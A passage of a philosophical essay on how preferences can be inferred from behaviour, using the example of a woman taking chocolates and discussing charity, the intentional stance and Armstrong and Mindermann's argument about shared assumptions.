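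We can avoid part of this problem with two weaker assumptions. One is that if the woman has preferences about chocolate, she usually acts on them, which excludes the perverse reading without implying that she has any. The other is that a habit doesn't change as soon as someone receives new information. Suppose we tell her that the chocolates are stale and she immediately stops taking them. Then she wasn't acting from that sort of habit, so only the liking reading remains of the three, and we have reached it without assuming that she wants anything.

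But the claim that people usually act on their preferences still assumes something about what preferences are. If we define a preference by its effects on choice, the claim is close to true by definition. If a preference is an inner state that could have other effects, the claim needs evidence, perhaps from what pleases or disappoints the person. Lewis's principle of charity is a similar assumption, since it sets out which attitudes to expect before we decide which ones a particular person has.

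We can't defend such assumptions by saying that they improve our predictions, because all three readings fit everything the woman does. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes the preference stance from Dennett's intentional stance because people adopt the preference stance to find out what someone wants so that they can satisfy it, not to predict behaviour better. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what others want and where those others go wrong, and infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. If these shared assumptions were wrong about the woman, her friends could all agree that she likes chocolate and be mistaken.
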